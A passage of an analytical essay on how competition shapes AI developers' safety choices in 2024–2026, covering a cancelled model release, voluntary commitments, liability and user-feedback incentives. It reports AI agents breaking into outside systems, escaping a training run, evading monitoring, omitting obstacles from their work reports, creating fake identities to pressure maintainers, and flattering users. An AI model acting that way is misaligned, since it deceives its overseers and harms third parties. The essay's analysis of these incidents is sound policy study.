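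The improvement and the first fault are closely related. Suppose a customer asks an agent to book a flight and the payment fails. A lazy agent would give up, while a persistent one might find another employee's card details in a shared folder and use them, which would finish the job but horrify the customer. The agent should look for another permitted way to pay and ask if there isn't one. Training that rewards finished tasks can easily produce an agent that uses the other employee's card. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's current head of safety systems, as saying that in safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

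GPT-6.2 Astra followed 50 days after the cancellation and still had some trouble reporting honestly on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger thezvi) rates the model's alignment as similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most tests, but finds it more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. It was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because stronger models are harder to test and take on harder tasks.

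These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than the cancelled model. OpenAI may have fixed most of the fault or accepted a milder version of it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the cancellation but objects that outsiders have to take the company's word for such judgements.

### What the cancellation cost

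OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, where a new flagship would have attracted attention. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day of the announcement. Jackson reports that some irritated users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, which is weak evidence that they did.

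The delay was short. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the cancelled model, OpenAI's customers got a stronger flagship 17 to 47 days late, depending on when in October the cancelled model would have launched. But GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's best model on sale for only 75 days, so even a few weeks can be a large part of the time in which a flagship sells at the highest prices.

Rivals also moved ahead during the gap. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) reports these scores on an index of overall ability published by the independent tester Artificial Analysis:

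| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | about 57 |

Before 17 November, OpenAI's best public model was behind both Google's and Anthropic's. GPT-6.1 Astra might have narrowed the gap, but OpenAI never published enough about it to show by how much. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* listed prices 20 percent below those of GPT-6 Astra. The lower prices could reflect stronger competition, lower running costs, or both.

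Other facts reduce the estimate. OpenAI kept the underlying model and planned to train it further, so it did not lose most of its investment. It also released the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol at the conference, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*, so it still had something to show. A flagship that misled its users would have lost some customers anyway. OpenAI probably lost a significant amount of money and some prestige by cancelling the release, but the cancellation did not threaten its place among the leading developers.

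### Why OpenAI slowed down

An unreliable agent is a worse product, which might be enough to explain the cancellation. A business that lets an agent handle its accounts needs to know what the agent has done. Outlook Business' *GPT-6 Astra Explained* points out that OpenAI is competing with Anthropic for business customers. OpenAI had already withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

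Product quality is a weaker explanation for the pauses in training, since customers were not yet using those models. It also doesn't explain all the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, because some of them make the product worse for honest customers. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on hacking would prevent some agencies and businesses from strengthening their own defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It also warned users that its checks might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security.

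Reputation may have mattered more than usual because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. The break-ins had been in the news for two months when OpenAI cancelled the launch, and Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to the safety concerns. One more incident could have hurt OpenAI more than a missed launch. But this explanation could fit almost anything OpenAI did. If the company had released GPT-6.1 Astra, one could have said it wanted to impress investors with faster growth.

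Some of the timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to the threat of legislation. In July, members of Congress introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would require companies to be able to shut their models down, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). On 10 August, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta if they did not act themselves. OpenAI announced its slowdown eight days later, and TechSpot questioned how much the threat had influenced the decision. Florida's attorney general was also suing OpenAI and had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside checks. Cancelling a model voluntarily could help OpenAI argue that such an order was unnecessary.

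The senator's letter cannot have started the slowdown. By 21 July, OpenAI had accepted slower research in return for stricter controls, and it paused work on Astra on 7 August, three days before the letter. The letter could still have influenced what OpenAI announced on 18 August and how it described the changes.

Existing law also complicates the case. OpenAI's safety framework, which SB 53 obliges it to follow, calls for stronger safeguards on a "Critical" model both during development and before release. Once OpenAI gave Astra that rating, holding the model back until the safeguards were ready was partly a legal duty. The European Commission's new powers had also taken effect only days before the August pause. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of voluntary restraint, because OpenAI attributed it to faults in the model's honesty and obedience, and said its stricter standards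 for these went beyond the framework.

Staff wanted more caution. Employees helped expose the rushed tests of 2024, and in April 2025 twelve former employees argued in a court filing that OpenAI's planned restructuring would encourage it to cut more corners. Many people at AI companies signed the 2026 petition for a slower pace. The head of safety systems explained the cancellation to the press, which suggests that safety staff had some influence over the decision. But there is no public account of employees forcing it, and they had been complaining for two years before OpenAI slowed down.

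Fear of catastrophe is the explanation closest to OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI has quoted its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as urging "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence. In a report on misaligned behaviour, the company wrote that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. This explanation also fits the training pauses, which reduced dangers inside the company, and OpenAI's decision to move safety research to the new secure systems first.

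Fear of catastrophe explains the releases less well, because a company that mainly feared losing control of its models would have had good reason to wait longer. OpenAI restarted a large run ten days after announcing the slowdown. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company was releasing models "at breakneck speed" in September. In November it sold GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model to reach its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI, although the model was harder to monitor than the previous one.

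These motives are compatible, and the public record does not show how much each contributed. Before July, OpenAI monitored only the training and internal uses it considered most dangerous. It extended monitoring to all training and tests with tools for its stronger models only after agents had broken into another company. OpenAI's rivals and chief executive were much the same as before, so neither can explain the change. More capable models had made the danger visible, and the public knew they were OpenAI's.

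The cancellation is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that competition always favours speed. OpenAI had a more capable model almost ready, its rivals were close and no law clearly required it to wait. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published the day after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, also acknowledges that the company's new requirements slow its releases. But OpenAI held back only for weeks, and only after others had suffered from its earlier mistakes. That fits easily with the weak form of the claim, since the incidents had made carelessness more damaging to OpenAI.

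### Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026, before these incidents, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not put it on general sale. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave about fifty organisations, including large technology companies and maintainers of widely used software, access for defensive work, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

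Anthropic gave up some sales by doing this, but fewer than it might seem. It offered the participants up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $125 per million of output, five times the price of its best public model at the time. A developer short of chips might also prefer a few customers who pay a high price, and describing a model as too dangerous to sell is good publicity. Even if Anthropic had these motives, the restriction would be no less useful to the public.

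By November the terms had become much looser. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together, which are the same underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Anthropic therefore loses only the customers who need help that Fable refuses and do not qualify for Mythos, probably a small share of the market.

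OpenAI sells its strongest hacking abilities in a similar way. With GPT-6 Astra, it offered them first to a small group of testers and then through a wider programme for defenders. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it planned to offer the version with fewer refusals only to a smaller, separately approved group. Such arrangements cost much less than a delay, because the developer can sell the model to most customers immediately and withhold only the most dangerous uses.

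Restricting access protects mainly against dangerous customers and does less when the model itself misbehaves. The UK AI Security Institute had legitimate access to a Mythos model for testing, yet the model created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to a public software project.

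## Promises made to governments, 2023 to 2026

A promise that rival developers make together should be easier to keep than one a developer makes alone, because nobody who keeps it falls behind the others. But this works only if somebody can see who is keeping it. Developers have made three such sets of promises to governments, none with a penalty for breaking them: to the White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and to the White House again in September 2026.

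### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to President Biden's administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. They promised to:

- test their models for dangerous abilities, using both staff and outsiders
- share information about risks with governments and each other
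- protect their model weights from theft
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- label AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
- study the risks of AI to society
- use AI to help with problems such as climate change and cancer

The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, such as GPT-4, so it did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signing company's own best model. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

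Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives only relevant staff access to its model weights. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

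| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was slightly over half. The journal's summary puts it at 52 percent and the paper itself at 53 or 54 percent.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two points out of three, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Some of the zeros are less alarming because Meta was giving away the weights of its main models at the time, and several other signers largely built products on models that others had trained.

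### What a score based on disclosure misses

A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything about their conduct. A company might guard its weights well without saying how, since a description of its defences could help a thief. But at least one company published enough to earn each of the three security points, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

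Companies could also earn points without doing much. All 16 received credit for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, though it was unclear whether anyone shared warnings there. Fourteen received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because none of their models produced either. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

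The larger problem is that a yes-or-no indicator cannot measure quality. If companies earn a point for testing their models, a week of testing counts as much as six months. OpenAI came top for a period that included its one-week test of GPT-4o. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes an OpenAI whistleblower as saying of that test, "We basically failed at the process."

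Transformer found similar weaknesses in the rewards for reporting flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered these rewards but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that the promise was worded so vaguely that even such a limited programme arguably kept it. Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mentioned. Meta replied that it tested for the ability to hack autonomously, which could be an early step towards self-copying.

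A high score also does not show that the promise changed what the company did. OpenAI and Anthropic were already testing their models when they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it and whether they would have done it anyway.

The results for individual indicators are still useful despite these problems. All 16 companies published their models' abilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since listing abilities also advertises the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every risk named in the commitments. They were also the only two to show that they shared non-public information with the government. OpenAI had the top score but earned no point for reporting its model's limitations.

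### Safety frameworks and missing reports

In May 2024, at a summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more signed later. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits in their frameworks, which each company set for itself.

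This promise was better designed than most from 2023 because it had a deadline and anyone could check whether a company had published a document. About a dozen of the 20 signers had published one by around the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the last days before the summit. France's Mistral and China's Zhipu were among those that missed the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft and said a revised version would follow within three months, but took six months to publish it.

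Companies that had frameworks did not always publish a safety report when they released a new model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later, explaining that the first release had been experimental. A group of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and published one the following month.

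Because Google published its report late, customers had to decide whether to use the model without seeing the test results, and outside experts could not object until it was already in wide use. The delay does not prove that Google skipped the tests, which it may well have finished before the launch.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asks independent experts to grade developers on safety. In December 2025 they gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI more capable than humans. These grades predate the 2026 break-ins, but their order is close to what Wang and colleagues found using a different method. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead both lists.

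### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times). Microsoft and Amazon had both signed the 2023 commitments.

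The accord provides for four layers of controls:

- **Internal controls** monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and should prevent it from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator** makes an independent assessment of the controls.
- **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

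OpenAI's slow response to the agent that escaped nine days before the signing illustrates how the accord's layers of oversight are meant to work together. The internal team should find out why staff took hours to stop the run, the auditor should test whether the company has fixed the problem, and the board committee should step in if it hasn't.

The board committee could be the most useful of the four if managers ignore their own staff. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Directors who heard such warnings directly could overrule the executives, if they had the power and the will.

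Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it contains no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and sets no standards for who may serve as an auditor. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor and need not publish the audits. The accord does not specify what a board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, and it sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

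The companies that signed the accord made a promise, but they left it unclear what would count as keeping it. In the sentence that introduces the four layers, the signers say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt them, which a former government reviewer of foreign investments fairly criticises in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. They add in the closing text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

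AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that the companies were already taking some of the promised steps or had previously committed to them. For example, all the signers except xAI had promised outside testing in 2023.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines they agreed:

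| By the end of | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| December 2026 | Set up a staff team that watches over the safety of its models |
| December 2026 | Say which technical controls it will introduce and when |
| January 2027 | Put minimum standards for those controls into effect |
| January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check that it is keeping the accord |

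These are easier to check than most of the 2023 commitments, because a company either has an auditor on 31 December or it doesn't. The board meeting is a weaker promise, because the companies only "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every deadline before anyone outside had examined any of its models.

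### Can audits help if they slow nobody down?

Gan expects developers to race as fast under the accord as before, because each still gains as much by speeding up. Making the four layers compulsory, which the signers suggest might eventually make sense, would not change this, because each developer would still choose its own speed.

One reply is that audits can reduce the danger without slowing anyone, by making developers put more effort into safety. Gan's figures give this some support. If all three developers doubled the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5 to 10 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent, even if they raised the share for capability research from 50 to 59 percent. If they all raised the safety share to 25 percent, the danger would fall slightly further than if one developer gave up nearly all its capability research while the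 other two kept racing.

But the accord does not require any developer to spend more on safety, and an auditor who finds the controls working has no reason to ask for more spending. Audits might make existing safety work more productive, though racing developers would again offset part of the safety benefit by developing AI faster.

Audits could also delay releases, an effect that Gan's model leaves out. This would happen if an auditor found a serious fault and the board held the AI model back until engineers had fixed it. If every signer followed the same practice, none would lose much by it. The accord calls for companies to fix such faults, but does not require them to do so before release.

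Published audits would also give rival developers evidence about each other's safety practices. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can hold back only if each can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors also depends on evidence about them. Unpublished audits don't provide this evidence. The signers' regular meetings on safety standards might provide a little, although Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

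### Whether a broken promise is deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that mislead consumers. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a comment on the 2023 commitments by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues that this power extends to broken voluntary promises. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary agreement on transferring Europeans' data to the United States. It has also challenged companies that claimed to follow their industry's own advertising principles.

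Careful wording doesn't always protect a company, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement makes on a reasonable consumer. In a warning mainly about personal data, the FTC told AI companies to keep their commitments to customers "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", according to MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises*.

A safety promise would be a harder case. The FTC could easily show that a company had failed to hire an auditor by the date it had announced, but it would struggle to show that a company's controls were not "robust". It would also have to show that the promise was likely to influence consumers' choices. An audit might matter to a hospital choosing a supplier, but probably not to somebody who wants help with a cover letter.

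The FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, and that the agency plans to question senior executives. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the FTC confirmed the investigation without saying whether it had found any violations.

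Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the AI task force, which agreed the accord's deadlines with the companies. He therefore knows what the companies promised, but he might be reluctant to announce that an agreement the president had praised was failing.

Even vigorous enforcement would have a limited effect, because the law on deception punishes companies for false statements but lets them be openly careless. A company that fears a lawsuit can keep its promise, but it can also make vaguer promises or, like Anthropic with its promise to pause, publicly withdraw one before breaking it. Enforcement could therefore make companies' promises more honest but also weaker.

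Lina Khan, who headed the FTC when the companies made the 2023 commitments, now calls self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). The record of those commitments is more mixed, since the most important frontier AI companies kept many of them, at least on paper.

### Why companies under the same pressure behave differently

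Wang and colleagues' scores for the companies range from 13 to 83 percent. If competition forced every company to do as little as it could get away with, the scores would be low and close together. Some of the spread arose because Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off and several companies made promises that barely applied to their business. But the scores also differ among the frontier developers, even though these companies sell similar products and compete for many of the same customers and engineers.

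Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with about 40 percent for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Both the July and September signers had more than 15 months to publish their documents, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the commitments better.

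Joining the forum may improve a company's conduct, since the forum publishes technical guidance on safety, or the companies that joined may have been those that already cared about safety. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations. Signing early did not guarantee a high score either, since Inflection signed in July and scored 37 percent.

A company's position in the race might also matter. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. This could describe xAI, which began years after its main rivals, and perhaps Google when it was trying to overtake OpenAI in early 2025. If so, the companies were under different pressure, and competition could still explain why they behaved differently. But Anthropic was also a young company with much larger rivals when it published the first safety framework.

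Competition is also a poor explanation for failures that save hardly any time. Once a developer has tested a model, a few people can quickly write up the results while others prepare the launch. Several of xAI's rivals did this and still released models as often as xAI. The priorities of a company's leaders seem a more likely cause, unless the company never ran the tests.

These differences count against the strong claim if it means that the market dictates how careful a developer can be, since managers clearly have some choice. But competition may still have an effect, because each of these companies might have been more careful without rivals. OpenAI's shrinking test periods are better evidence on that point, since they show how one company changed as its competition grew.

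Companies can keep most of these promises with little sacrifice. Publishing a framework or hiring an auditor delays nothing, and a company can usually test a model more thoroughly by paying for more staff. The clearest exception is the Seoul promise to withhold a model whose risks are too high, but each company decides for itself what is too high. The strong claim is about precautions that slow a developer down or lose it customers, and governments have asked for almost none of these.

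## What users, business customers and courts reward

A developer that breaks a promise to a government usually faces no penalty, but a careless one can lose customers or a lawsuit. Users, companies that build on AI models, and courts might therefore push developers to adopt some of the costly safety practices that governments have not asked for.

### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

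OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. The update added a reward signal to the model's reinforcement learning, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thinks the new signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

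OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users before launch, and they seemed to like it. The update also did well in automated tests of behaviour. Some expert testers, who talk at length with each new model, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but no test before launch measured it.

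A few experts were uneasy about the update, but OpenAI launched it because its metrics were good and users liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a blogger, thinks the biggest mistake was to overrule the experts because of the metrics.

OpenAI finished the launch on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, user feedback and other signs had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

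Users' approval twice pushed OpenAI towards flattery, a harmful trait, first in training and then in the decision to launch. Within days, users also helped to correct it. One reason they did both may be that a thumbs-up records how somebody feels about a single answer, while the harm from flattery builds up over many conversations. A thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

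The correction was quick because the flattery was crude. A slightly less flattering model might have done as well in the user tests without causing alarm afterwards.

OpenAI's account does not mention competitors, and a developer with no rivals could make the same mistake. The episode is therefore better evidence of what customers reward than of a race between developers. But rivals make users' approval more valuable, because dissatisfied users can switch.

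Before the episode, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and OpenAI measured deception and invented facts mainly to track its progress. Afterwards, it promised to treat such faults as reasons to block a launch even when user tests looked good, to test for sycophancy and to give its expert testers more weight. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 suggests that OpenAI took at least the first promise seriously.

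### Firms that build on someone else's model

Many people use AI through products from companies that didn't develop the underlying model. A travel agency might run a chatbot on a model it rents from a frontier developer. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency has a reason to want a safer model.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, and then each firm negotiates a fee with it. Each firm can add safety training of its own, using data better suited to its business, before they all compete for sales. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

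c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the firm's own safety training and n is the provider's, both measured in training examples. The provider's general data is less useful for the firm's particular task, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how much of its value carries over. β measures how quickly more training reduces accidents. The firm's cost with a perfectly trained model is a, and b determines how much fines and lost reputation add to that cost when training falls short.

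When a firm makes its chatbot safer, its costs fall and it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The firm gains from taking those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. Each firm therefore does more safety training than would maximise the firms' joint profit.

The size of this effect depends on the number of firms, m, and on how similar their products are, γ, which runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1. In Tsoy's formulas, a given cut in one firm's costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to that firm as to the industry, or 2.3 times as much with five firms and γ at 0.5. In that case, if β is 1, each firm aims for about 53 percent more safety training than would maximise industry profit. The excess disappears when γ is 0.

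This is too much safety only from the industry's point of view. If we also count consumers' gains from lower prices and larger supply, the same five firms provide about 3 percent too little safety. Neither calculation includes harm from accidents to consumers that the firms don't pay for.

Adding competitors also lowers each firm's profits, which gives it less reason to spend money on reducing its costs. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target for safety training by about 17 percent. Competition can therefore make firms do more safety training than they would jointly choose but still leave their products less safe than in a market with fewer firms.

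The provider, by contrast, benefits from safety only through its fees. Suppose extra safety training would save a firm $1 million a year, and the firm and the provider have equal bargaining power. Under a flat subscription, the fee would rise by about $500,000. The provider pays for all the training but receives only half of the benefit, so it may stop too early. The firms would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but each negotiates its own fee after the provider has decided how much training to do.

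When a provider does too little on safety, firms that do some training of their own make up the difference, usually at greater expense. The shortfall makes the final products less safe only where the provider does all the training. Even there, strong competition among the firms may raise what they will pay for safety enough to offset it.

Tsoy sketches an extension with several providers, in which competition lowers their fees but leaves their spending on safety unchanged. This is compatible with the models of AI races, because Tsoy assumes that providers gain nothing by releasing first and that safety training doesn't delay release or make the product less useful. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk.

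The model thus mainly covers safety that customers will pay for. If an accident harms only outsiders, and nobody fines the firm or thinks worse of it, then b is zero and the firm won't pay the provider for training to prevent the accident.

The higher fee is also a prediction, not a measurement of what real buyers pay. Even a large business that compares suppliers' test results may struggle to tell a safe model from one that hasn't failed yet. It also has much more reason to pay for an agent that reports honestly on its work than for controls that stop the developer's experimental agents from breaking into a stranger's computers.

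### What regulation does in Tsoy's model

| Measure | Effect on safety | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety for the firms' products | Rises if the minimum is stricter than what firms already choose | Firms may stop using AI |
| Minimum safety for the provider's model, with audits | Never falls, but firms may do less training themselves | The provider may leave the market |
| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Lower profits may slow the adoption of AI |
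| Subsidies for safety training | Rises if they go to whoever decides the final level of safety | They cost public money |

If auditors make a provider double its safety training in a market where every firm also trains its own chatbot, the firms respond by doing less safety training themselves. Customers see no improvement unless the provider's training alone now exceeds the total the firms were aiming for. The audit could still be worthwhile, because one provider can often train a model for everyone more cheaply than each firm can separately.

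Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider changes nothing in this model, since the provider recovers the money through higher fees. New liability makes products safer if training can prevent most accidents. If many accidents would happen anyway, the added cost cuts everyone's profits, and firms may spend less on safety. Tsoy assumes that regulators can measure safety and enforce their rules perfectly, so all four measures would probably work less well in practice than they do in the model.

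### Lawsuits over harm to users

In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February after becoming attached to one of the chatbots. Garcia argued that the company lacked proper safety measures and did not respond adequately when her son expressed thoughts of self-harm. Other families then brought similar cases.

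A year after Garcia sued, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others, Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* quotes the filing in Garcia's case, which described a "mediated settlement in principle". The parties did not disclose the terms, so other developers could not learn from the case how much such harm might cost them.

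The ban on minors is an example of costly restraint, because conversation is the company's main product. The company probably acted partly out of fear of the courts and of damage to its reputation. But the lawsuits had also alarmed politicians in California, so it may have been trying to prevent stricter laws. The ban does not seem to have ruined the business, which had monthly revenue of $5.3 million in August 2026, ten months after the announcement.

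OpenAI faces many more cases, 33 of which are proceeding together, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, fed delusions or gave dangerous advice.

One couple is suing OpenAI, accusing it of skipping necessary safety tests to keep up with Google, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court* (2026). Their son, Sam Nelson, died at 19 in May 2025 after taking a combination of drugs and alcohol. They say that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him about drugs but began doing so after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. If they prove that OpenAI skipped the tests to keep up and they win, a court will have held a developer liable for rushing. OpenAI responded that Nelson had used a version that is no longer available and that it had since strengthened ChatGPT's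 safeguards.

The parents' complaint also suggests that users corrected little in April 2025. The parents say GPT-4o had been giving their son harmful advice since the previous year. If so, restoring the older version removed the flattery users had noticed but would have left the earlier fault in place.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent on its chatbots, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

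*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that the states did not wait for federal AI rules. They can act now under consumer law, but, as with the FTC's power over broken promises, a company can partly protect itself by claiming less. OpenAI would find it harder to answer the states' complaints about how it designed its chatbots by changing its wording.

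None of this yet shows how much liability will cost a frontier developer. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the families suing OpenAI in San Francisco still did not know whether it could be held legally responsible. Both OpenAI and Character.AI had added protections for young users by January, before any of the cases described here had produced a verdict. The prospect of a trial may be enough to change a company's behaviour, although bad publicity could have had the same effect.

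### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

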